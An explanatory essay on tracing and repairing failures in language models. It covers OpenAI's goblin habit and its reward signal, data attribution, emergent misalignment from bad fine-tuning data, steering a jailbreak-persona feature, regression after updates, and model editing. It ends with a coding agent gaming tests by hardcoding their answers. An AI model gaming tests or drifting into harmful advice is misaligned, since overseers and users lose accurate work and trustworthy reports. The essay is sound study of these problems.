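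A few months later GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and OpenAI looked at where the goblins occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

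Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. This is a correlation. It narrowed the search a great deal, but a prompt that asks for playful language might produce creature metaphors in any model, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about goblins. OpenAI thought that the prompt explained part of the habit. Because goblins had become more common from one model to the next, it also suspected the training.

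That training used reinforcement learning with a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI had its Codex agent compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for the outputs with creatures. This is stronger evidence than the 78-fold difference, because each comparison held the task constant. However, the outputs with creatures may also have been wittier throughout, and the wit may have raised their scores. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same outputs and scoring them again would have separated the two effects, but OpenAI reports no such test. The distinction hardly matters for the growth of the habit, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring output more likely, including any mention of goblins.

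OpenAI did not say how many datasets it audited. If the reward was higher for goblins in 16 out of 21, a reward that treated both kinds of output alike would score goblins higher in 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. If it was 160 out of 210, chance is practically ruled out. The percentage also doesn't show how much higher the reward was. A reward that was slightly higher for goblins in three quarters of the datasets would have had less effect than one that was much higher in half of them.

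Goblins also appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if goblins went from 78 to 156 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, they might have gone from 1 to 2 without it. The habit spreading from the Nerdy training would produce this pattern, but so would any other part of the training that encouraged creatures everywhere, such as a second reward signal. To tell these apart, OpenAI would have had to train the model once with the Nerdy reward and once without it, then count the goblins in ordinary answers. It reports no such experiment, and concludes only that the evidence "suggests" the habit had transferred. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's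 goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls the Nerdy training "the culprit", which is firmer than OpenAI's wording.

OpenAI's proposed route for the spread is a loop. The Nerdy reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins. Developers then reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns to imitate them. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

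Imitation alone would not make goblins more common, because a model that learns from a random sample of its own answers should go on producing them at about the same rate. The loop requires answers with many goblins to be overrepresented in the sample, or to lose the prompt that went with them. Suppose that ordinary answers contain 1 goblin per 10,000 and Nerdy answers 78, and that a tenth of the fine-tuning examples are Nerdy answers without the Nerdy prompt. The examples will then contain

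0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 78 = 8.7 goblins per 10,000

and the model will learn to mention goblins nearly nine times as often in ordinary conversation. The real share is unknown, and finding goblins in the data does not show how much they contributed. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. By then the habit clearly no longer depended on anyone choosing that personality.

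All of this comes from the company that trained the models, and outsiders can't check it because they lack the reward signal and the data. But they can test whether such a habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always included the word "Goblin". They did this separately under 15 different system prompts, then tested each resulting model under the other prompts. Models trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under most other prompts. For some more distinctive prompts, the habit was largely limited to the prompt used in training.

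Zhao and colleagues could partly predict this spread before training. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its state with no system prompt. For the goblin habit and three other behaviours, habits spread less when the distance was larger, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. The relation is probably more than a coincidence, because habits spread further when the researchers first trained the model to give its default answers under a prompt. The experiments make OpenAI's explanation more plausible but do not confirm it, because they used supervised fine-tuning in which every example contained the word, whereas OpenAI's reward only made such answers somewhat more likely.

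### Estimating the influence of training examples

OpenAI could search its data for goblins because the habit consisted of a few words, but flattery and reckless advice have no specific words to search for. Data attribution methods estimate which training examples contributed most to a given output. Developers previously relied more on manual checks, and Stanford DAWN's *Debugging Training Data for Software 2.0* (2018) lists many of them. One is to train a classifier to guess which source each example came from. If it succeeds easily, a model trained on the data may learn to use the source as a shortcut, as the pneumonia classifier did with hospitals. Such checks can find a flaw in the data, but they don't link it to a particular output.

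The obvious way to measure the influence of one example is to train the model again without it. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for 50 examples from a training set of only 1,024 pieces of text, using GPT2-small, a very small language model. Because the random seed also changes the result, each removal had to be repeated with 50 seeds, and each seed needed one more run with all the data. This took 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs.

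Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the output to be explained, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss on z changes as that weight increases. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the gradient into a movement of the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss curves gently. ∇L(z′) converts that movement into a change in the loss on z′, and dividing by the number of training examples gives the predicted effect of removing z. If the result is positive, removing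 z would make the output less likely, so z supported the output.

Suppose the baker has a program that forecasts her next flour order, and its only weight, w, is the forecast. Her past orders are 18, 20, 22, 20 and, at Christmas, 120 kilos. The loss on an order y is ½(w − y)², so training settles on the average, 40 kilos, which is far too much for an ordinary week. For the Christmas order, the gradient is 40 − 120 = −80 and the curvature is 1. The estimated effect of removing that order is −80 / 5 = −16, which would lower the forecast to 24 kilos. Retraining on the other four orders gives 20. The estimate correctly attributes the high forecast to the Christmas order and predicts 16 of the 20 kilos by which the forecast falls. It falls short because the formula treats the removal as a very small change to the training data, when it actually removes one order out of five.

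This is easy arithmetic with one weight, but the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion rows and a billion columns. Nobody can store a table of 10¹⁸ entries, let alone invert it, so researchers use approximations. Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and scores each training example by how closely its gradient matches that of the output. K-FAC, a more elaborate method, builds a simplified Hessian for each layer. Both still need a gradient for every training example they score. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied a version of K-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights. The method took so much computation that these models were smaller than the assistant whose answers the study was meant to explain.

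The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum from which the loss rises in every direction. Developers rarely train large models that far, and the loss may be flat or fall in some directions. Standard mathematical corrections exist for this, but as Sindlinger and colleagues point out, they make the result a less faithful measure of what the formula was meant to estimate, the effect of removing an example.

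### How well attribution works

To test the approximations, Sindlinger and colleagues needed cases in which they knew where a behaviour came from. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again after taking out every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a point of grammar or a particular fact. They kept the test questions that the full model answered correctly and the other did not. Then they checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores had the property. The table shows the best result that any of the approximations gave for each kind of property in models trained on about 5 billion tokens. (For "himself" and "herself", the share was considerably higher in models trained on less text.)

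| What the model had learned | Example | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Order of words in questions, and words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Agreement of "himself" and "herself" | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a general collection of text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
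| Facts, from Wikipedia | The same | 26% |

Most of these results are far better than chance, and some of the apparent misses were reasonable. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself" but could still teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. However, the researchers got these scores by comparing each correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed only in the property being tested. The method worked much less well for some of the grammar without such a pair, and a developer investigating a real failure may not have one.

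The results for facts are a reason to be cautious about the whole approach. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, and 19% mentioned both. When the researchers removed the sentences that linked the names, along with many that mentioned only one of them, the share of facts the model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model could evidently answer many of the questions from indirect evidence spread across many sentences. When a model does this, no short list of examples is the cause of its answer, however good the method used to find them.

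Simpler tools often do as well as attribution methods. A keyword search found the relevant sentences for "himself" and "herself" every time. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler tools on several practical tasks, and no method was best at all of them. One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a gradient-based method called LESS scored 0.627 with a model of 8 billion weights. When some of the harmless examples were polite refusals of unsafe requests, its score fell to 0.372, because it did not separate similarity in style from similarity in effect. WildGuard, a classifier that judges the text of each example without using the model under investigation, scored 0.827 on the first version of the task and 0.817 on the version with refusals.

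Attribution did better at tracing facts after Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training text so that shared words were less useful as clues. With the same model, gradient similarity ranked 62.6% of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 31.3% for keyword search. But a method that needs less computation, comparing the model's internal representations of two texts, ranked 62.5% in its top 50. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the published comparisons between keyword search and gradient-based methods as conflicting, and the results seem to depend largely on how each test was built.

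Much more accurate estimates are possible, but they take more computation. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) presents a method that works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate how each example's weight in the loss affected the final output, instead of approximating the Hessian. When the researchers removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, the method's predictions of the resulting losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses after retraining. Existing methods did no better than guessing. The comparison held the random seed and the order of the data fixed, so the predictions were for that particular model and not for models trained with other seeds.

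Tracing outputs this way requires a separate pass back through the training run for each one, and each pass takes about as much computation as training. A developer might accept that for one serious failure after a short fine-tuning run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by tracing combinations of outputs together and reconstructing the individual results. The method was tested on a tiny language model, with 92 million weights.

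Tracing a behaviour is harder still in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training examples as it trains. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a small model to see whether attribution could find its source. A few fine-tuning examples first taught the model to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Early in reinforcement learning, some answers containing "QZXBT" then received a bonus. An earlier, closely matched experiment had shown that answers given the bonus were a real cause of the behaviour. Training without them reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of other answers made no difference.

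About 40% of the answers that the attribution methods ranked highest had a bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size alone, without any information about "QZXBT", worked as well or better in two of three runs. The methods had found the steps at which the model learned a lot, not specifically the steps that caused the behaviour. When Nautiyal scored individual answers instead, the results changed from run to run, and even between two batches of answers from the same model. This preprint by one researcher covers one behaviour in a model with 1.5 billion weights, so it does not establish what is possible with larger models. The results suggest that OpenAI's direct comparison of rewards was a better way to investigate the goblins than a general attribution method would have been.

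### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers about subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later work produced the same effect in several families of models, with bad medical advice and with examples of reward hacking.

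Two comparisons help to narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on harmless versions of the same datasets did not have a comparable effect, so further training alone does not explain the harmful behaviour. Models also did not become broadly harmful when the training examples said that the insecure code was for educational purposes, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. What the model learned seems to have depended on what the code implied about its author.

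The model may have already learned to imitate malicious characters from its pre-training text, and fine-tuning may have made one of them more prominent. Researchers investigated this using interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of these activations that tend to correspond to a recognisable kind of content. They can measure how strongly a feature is present and can also strengthen it artificially, which is called steering.

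Suppose a model's activations are just two numbers, (2, 1), instead of thousands, and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The feature's strength is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. To steer the model, a researcher adds five times the direction to the activations, which gives (5, 5) and raises the strength to 7. The rest of the model then runs on the altered numbers. Since the weights and the prompt have not changed, any difference in the answer must come from the addition. Steering can therefore test whether the feature affects the answer, whereas finding that the feature is active shows only a correlation.

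*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steered models that had not been fine-tuned on anything harmful. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, steering with 9 of the 29 selected features produced coherent emergent misalignment. The strongest feature, labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Evidently, something in the model could produce the behaviour even before harmful fine-tuning.

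This does not prove that fine-tuning works through the same feature. To show that, researchers need to suppress the feature in a fine-tuned model and see whether the harmful answers stop. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which suppressing such features reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it, so they are probably only part of the explanation. They also cite a competing account that attributes much of the variation to the dataset's structure and the task's difficulty for the model. The experiments behind that account were more artificial.

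A related technique can show where in the input a habit takes effect. In their goblin models, Zhao and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer with those from the model before fine-tuning, then counted how many goblins remained. When the habit was confined to its training prompt, replacing the activations for the system prompt removed many of the goblins. In the model whose habit had spread widely, replacing the activations for the marker that opens the assistant's turn was more effective. That marker is the same in every conversation. An engineer could use this kind of result to judge whether a habit is confined to one product or will appear in others.

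Paulo and colleagues asked whether some harmful training examples contribute more to emergent misalignment than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an openly published model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and another language model judged about 45% of the answers to be misaligned. They scored the training examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and trained the model again, using 12 combinations of random seed and data order for each condition.

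| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores were informative, since removing examples from opposite ends of the ranking had opposite effects. WildGuard's harmfulness ratings were less useful here than for finding hidden unsafe examples, because every example in this dataset was bad. *Concept Influence* (2026) applied the same kind of test to insecure code and other datasets, and also observed that examples within one category differ in how much misalignment they produce.

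Even with the most influential fifth removed, the model still gave harmful answers 40% of the time. In a separate experiment, Paulo and colleagues found that training on 5% of the examples, chosen at random, produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them. The cause was spread through the dataset, so deleting a few bad examples would not have removed it. The rankings also worked less well when the researchers used them to filter data for a different model, so an example that does a lot of damage in one model may matter less in another.

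### Asking the model

A user who gets a bad answer can ask the model to explain it, and the model will usually offer a reason. It produces that reason in the same way as any other text, so sounding convincing is not evidence that the reason is right. A tester has to check it against something they know independently.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a way to test whether a piece of information in the prompt influenced a model's answer. Suppose a baker asks her AI assistant how much flour to order. The assistant has last week's invoice for 20 kilos and an email about Christmas that argues for 200, and it answers "200". The tester removes the email, changes nothing else, and asks four more times. If the assistant now answers "20" every time, the email influenced the original answer. If it still answers "200", the email did not, because the assistant would have given that answer anyway.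 The tester can then ask the assistant which information changed its answer and mark the reply right or wrong, regardless of whether 200 kilos was a sensible order.

The paper reports that training on counterfactual answers of this kind makes models better at identifying what they used, which implies that they are imperfect at it without the training. That is a reason to treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis to test. If the assistant says the email caused its behaviour, an engineer can delete the email and try again, which takes a minute and does not depend on the assistant's honesty or insight.

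*Did the Model Use That?* acknowledges a limit of the measure. The measure detects whether the answer depends on a piece of information, which can differ from what the model relied on internally. If 20 kilos appears in both the invoice and a note on the baker's calendar, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither counts as influential, although the model may have used both.

Causes in training are harder to test, because the tester cannot delete them from the prompt. Planted behaviours could help. Nautiyal knew why his model wrote "QZXBT", so he could have checked the model's explanation against the real cause. When the cause is unknown, even an explanation that passes the removal test can miss the fault. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, if asked why it had mentioned a goblin, might have replied that its system prompt called for playful language. A tester who removed the prompt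 would have seen nearly all the goblins disappear and might well have accepted this explanation, while the reward signal went on producing more of them.

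## Repairing a model without causing new failures

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal, then removed the signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. When employees tried the new model in Codex and saw goblins again, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress them. The habit is still in the model's weights, so users who like the creatures can bring them back with a command OpenAI published that starts Codex without the instruction.

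### The available repairs

When a failure is new, the obvious choice is a rollback, which restores the previous version. OpenAI undid the sycophantic GPT-4o update this way in about a day. But a rollback also removes whatever the update improved. It would have worked poorly for the goblin references, which had been spreading since GPT-5.1, because OpenAI would have had to give up several versions' worth of progress.

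In mid-March 2026 OpenAI instead withdrew the Nerdy personality, the source of most of the goblins. This required no change to the model, but it did nothing about the goblins in ordinary answers.

A prompt instruction also takes effect without retraining, but the model may not follow it. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested coding agents with old and revised versions of their written instructions. Across four agents, the revised versions raised the share of runs in which the agent took the required action by an average of 23 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 62% to 81%, so it still left out the action in about one run in five. An instruction can also cause problems beyond the behaviour it targets, as Anthropic's word limit did in Claude Code.

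An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. It suits failures that are easy to recognise, such as Thai characters in an English sentence, but a list of banned words would not catch flattery. A filter can also block appropriate uses of a word, as it would if it banned "goblin" in answers to people who play fantasy games.

Changing the training data or rewards can remove the cause of a failure, but it requires a training run and may overcorrect. Suppose a baker asks a model to total an invoice, and it correctly answers £34. If she replies "Are you sure?", it should keep its answer. If it had wrongly said £36 and she pointed out the correct price of salt, it should change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures these two behaviours separately and warns that making a model less sycophantic can also make it worse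 at accepting justified corrections.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Everything the update changed | Loses the update's improvements |
| Prompt instruction | Fast, no retraining | Products that use the prompt | The model may ignore it or apply it too widely |
| Output filter | Fast once someone has written it | Outputs that the filter can recognise | Blocks some good answers |
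| New data or rewards | Slow, needs a training run | Every product that uses the new model | Can change unrelated behaviour |
| Editing the weights | Fast, no full training run | Usually one fact at a time | Can change unrelated behaviour |

### Why a model cannot be patched like a function

A programmer who corrects a function can look up which parts of the program call it, and the other parts keep working as before. A learned model is not divided this way, because its behaviours share weights.

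Suppose a small spam filter adds up the weights of the features it finds in a message and rejects any message that scores 3 or more. An unknown sender adds 2.0, an invoice 2.0 and the word "urgent" 1.2. An invoice from a new supplier scores 4.0, so the filter rejects it. The programmer trains the filter on this one message, with the label "wanted". The update lowers the weights for unknown senders and invoices by the same amount, say 0.6, so the invoice now scores 2.8 and reaches the inbox.

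Lowering the filter's weight for unknown senders to fix its handling of invoices also affects messages that don't mention an invoice. An urgent plea for money from a stranger used to score 3.2, but now it scores 2.6 and the filter delivers it. A language model also uses many of the same weights to answer a question about bread and a request for a Python program, which is how training on insecure code could produce harmful advice about other subjects.

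This point predates language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls the problem entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper applies the principle to input features, learning settings, the selection of data and nearly every other adjustment. It argues from experience and gives no measurements. "Everything" is an exaggeration, since many outputs survive any given change, but developers cannot easily tell in advance which ones won't.

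Sculley and colleagues also warned about the temptation to train a second model to correct the first one's output instead of fixing the first. Suppose the second model subtracts 1.5 from the score of every invoice sent to a small business. A fraudulent invoice that scores 5.5 ends up at 4.0, which is still high enough for the filter to reject it. Later the developers retrain the filter, and it learns to give such invoices lower scores itself. The fraudulent invoice now scores 4.0 before the correction, which would be enough to reject it. But the second model still subtracts 1.5, which lowers the score to 2.5 and lets the invoice through, so improving the filter has made the whole system worse.

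### Negative flips

A developer can compare the old and new versions on the same tasks to see what a repair or update has broken. A negative flip is a task that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If a model's success rate on 10,000 tasks rises from 80% to 85%, it gets 500 more tasks right overall, but this could be the result of 800 newly correct tasks and 300 negative flips.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
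|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 7,700 | 300 |
| Old version wrong | 800 | 1,200 |

The new version solves 800 tasks that the old one failed, but it fails 300 that the old one solved. These 300 are called negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the subject, divides them by all 10,000 tasks, which gives a negative flip rate of 3%. Other researchers divide by the 8,000 tasks that the old version solved, which gives 3.75%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds another measure, the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. Here that is 300 out of 1,500, so the update introduced a fifth of the new version's errors.

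A customer may care more about the 300 new failures than the 800 fixes. Suppose a company relies on 20 tasks that the old version did correctly. If the new failures occur at random, the chance that at least one of those tasks stops working is 1 − 0.9625²⁰, or about 53%. The company would then have good reason to complain about the update, even though it made the model better on average.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, used six tests to measure flips in five updates to openly published language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The table shows how many of the old model's correct answers the new one lost.

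| Test | Content | Lowest and highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH | Harder maths | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP | Short programs | 10.1% to 14.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA | Hard multiple choice | 29.4% to 47.2% |

One HumanEval task describes two groups of n cars driving towards each other and asks for the number of collisions. The older Qwen model correctly returned n × n, but its successor returned n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs within a single group. With five cars in each group, the successor's formula gives 10 collisions instead of 25.

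Not all of these flips mean that a model lost an ability. GPQA has four options per question and the models scored close to chance, so many of the old model's right answers must have been lucky guesses, and a new model that also guesses would get three quarters of those questions wrong. The lowest rates, on GSM8K, are small enough that ordinary variation between runs could account for part of them. The coding results rest on few flips, only 10 to 17 per update on HumanEval. The models are also small, answered without a separate reasoning stage, and date from April 2025 or earlier, so the rates for today's largest models could be quite different.

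### Ways to reduce flips

Most methods keep the new model closer to the old one. In distillation, the new model learns to match both the old model's outputs and the correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter version by Xie and colleagues, which sets a limit on the flip rate and trains the model to stay within it. Other methods combine several models, or keep the old model in service and choose between the old and new answers case by case.

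*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers that must learn new categories. A classifier's margin is the gap between its score for the right category and its score for the next best. Adding categories tends to narrow the margin, so a slight shift in the scores can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The paper's training method is therefore designed to preserve the margins of the old categories.

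For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make the new version more compatible with the old one. The adapter reduced flips on multiple-choice tests while keeping most of the gain in accuracy, and worked best when the two versions were already close in accuracy. All of these methods involve a trade-off, because a model that follows its predecessor too closely also keeps some of the older model's mistakes.

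Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Choosing those requests requires a sign that the new answer may be a flip, and no single sign worked everywhere. Low confidence in the new model was the best sign on multiple-choice questions. It was less reliable for code, because a model can confidently write a fluent program that fails the tests. Comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text often helped with code.

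In the best of three trials, the method caught 5 of only 17 flips (29.4%) and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, the same kind of comparison caught a similar share, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly because the old model got other tasks wrong. Sheng and Lu also picked the warning signs after seeing the results. A developer would have to choose a warning sign beforehand and pay to run both models.

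### Editing the weights

Model editing corrects one fact by changing a few weights directly, without retraining. If it worked reliably, it would be the closest thing to patching a function. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), for example, researchers edited code-completion models to stop them from recommending outdated library functions.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common approach, which is to locate the place to edit and then change it. In a standard test, the edit should make a model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French". The new fact is false, so the model cannot have learned it already. The method searches for the token and layer where changing the activations most strongly steers the answer. The token is usually the last one in the subject's name, here "Darrieux".

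Next, the method searches for activations from that layer that would make the model answer "English". It then changes the layer's weights so that "Darrieux" produces those activations, while trying to keep the layer's output the same for a sample of other text.

Suppose the layer has only two weights, (3, 1), and receives the numbers (1, 2) for "Darrieux". Its output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, but it must be 10 to produce "English". The smallest sufficient change is to add (1, 2) to the weights. They become (4, 3), and the output becomes 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10. The effect on other names depends on how much their numbers overlap with those for "Darrieux".

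| Input to the layer | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| "Darrieux" (1, 2) | 5 | 10 |
| A name with no overlap (2, −1) | 5 | 5 |
| A name with some overlap (2, 1) | 7 | 11 |

The change to the last name was unintended. A real layer receives thousands of numbers for each token, which makes such overlaps easier to avoid, but as edits accumulate, each new one can disturb more of the earlier ones.

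Besides testing the edited sentence, researchers therefore check whether the new fact holds when they reword the question (generalisation) and whether unrelated answers stay the same (locality). *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also lists the model's general abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions, among the things to test, because they can decline as edits accumulate.

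This kind of editing requires a subject to locate and a target answer. ChatGPT's goblin habit had neither, because goblins appeared in metaphors about any topic.

### Whether edits hold up

Early papers on model editing reported success rates of about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six methods on ordinary questions that a model had got wrong, and on average only 38.5% of the edits produced a right answer. The main reason for the gap was a flaw in the usual test, which gave the model the correct preceding tokens at each step, so one mistake could not lead to another, and cut the answer off at the length of the correct one.

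When the model wrote freely, it often began with the right answer and then continued into a wrong one. After one edit that was supposed to produce "April 1st", the model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". With ROME, one of the more successful methods, 95.4% of a Llama model's answers were right when the researchers cut them to the correct length, but 47.8% were right when the model ran until it stopped on its own.

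Liu and colleagues tested whether an edited model had learned the new fact or only a link between two words. They edited models to give Danielle Darrieux's mother language as English instead of French, then gave them the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" to complete. With all nine editing methods they tried, the models tended to answer "English", the one language that was now wrong. An unedited model might also choose English as the natural contrast to French, which makes this result less conclusive. The reverse experiment gave stronger evidence. When the researchers edited in the statement that her mother language is *not* English, the models said that it was English.

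A developer who relied on editing would have to make many edits to the same model. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains that small unintended changes then add up and later edits can overwrite earlier ones. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, five of the six methods that Yang and colleagues tested had an average success rate of only 9.3%. The sixth, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5% but badly damaged the models' answers to unrelated questions.

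Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found damage that the usual editing tests miss. After 1,000 edits, three of the five combinations of model and method had fallen to the level of guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although the edits still appeared to succeed every time. Anand also gave one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, questions with three documents, one correct, one out of date and one deliberately misleading.

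| Qwen2.5-7B after 1,000 edits | MMLU | Questions with documents |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.75% | 59.2% |
| Cautious fine-tuning (LoRA) | 62.75% | 47.1% |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 45.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 2.9% |

After cautious fine-tuning, the model's MMLU score was unchanged, but the model was much worse at deciding which document to believe, even on facts that nobody had edited. Random changes of the same size caused almost none of this harm. The study is a preprint by one researcher, and its documents made the test unusually hard. Anand also used a smaller calibration sample than in the published settings for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which may have contributed to the collapses.

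Newer methods appear to withstand more edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports that its method preserved general abilities better than its rivals over 10,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested up to 500,000 edits and found that several methods with an added normalisation step remained stable in most settings, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit collapsed. Both papers present their own methods, so an independent test with freely written answers would be more convincing.

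Another approach stores the corrections outside the original weights and looks them up when a relevant question arrives. *UniEdit* (2025) found such methods the most robust to repeated edits. The performance of one of them, GRACE, hardly changed after many edits, but it rarely applied a correction when the question was reworded. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, GRACE left every unrelated answer intact but gave the corrected answer to about 2% of the questions it had been edited to fix.

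For now, editing is better suited to a few well-tested factual corrections than to routine maintenance. A developer who uses it should run the full set of evaluations afterwards, as they would after any other training.

### Automated repair of machine-learning software

AI agents that repair ordinary programs might also take over some of this work. Adnan and colleagues considered this possibility in their July 2026 study of 100 issues but did not test any repair tool. They observe that current coding agents are designed mainly for traditional software, and they call for people and AI to work together on machine-learning issues.

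Repairs to a machine-learning model are hard to check because its results can vary between runs, whereas a test of an ordinary program usually passes or fails. In one TensorFlow issue, developers repeatedly reproduced a problem and got inconsistent results, so they could not tell whether a patch had improved the model's accuracy. In other issues, developers ran the model with several random seeds or used statistical tests before they accepted a change. An AI agent that ran its patch once and saw a better score might report an improvement that was due to chance.

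The study is weaker evidence that agents cannot reach the right files. Machine-learning issues needed repairs outside the code more often than other issues did, but most of those repairs were to libraries and configuration, which an agent can often edit as easily as code. Only 41 of the 988 activities and comments that the researchers labelled were specific to machine learning, so much of the maintenance in these four projects was ordinary software work, which coding agents already do.

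## AI-written code that passes its tests and is still wrong

A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex can write code, run the project's tests, read the error messages and try again until the tests pass. Developers also use tests to reward models when training them to write code, and to score models when comparing them. But tests check only a small sample of what a program does, so code can pass every test and still be wrong.

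Suppose the baker wants a function that works out how many 25-kilo sacks of flour to buy. It should divide the number of kilos she needs by 25 and round up. She gives the agent three tests: 20 kilos should return 1 sack, 50 should return 2, and 60 should return 3. The agent writes:

```python
def sacks(kilos):
    if kilos == 20: return 1
    if kilos == 50: return 2
    if kilos == 60: return 3
    return 0
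```

This function passes all three tests by listing their answers, which programmers call hardcoding. It fails a fourth test that the agent has not seen, returning 0 instead of 2 for 40 kilos. Another wrong function calculates its answers by dividing by 20 and rounding down, and it happens to pass all four tests.

| Kilos needed | Right answer | Hardcoded | Divide by 20, round down |
|---|---|---|---|
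| 20 (visible test) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 (visible test) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 (visible test) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 40 (hidden test) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 (no test) | 4 | 0 | 5 |

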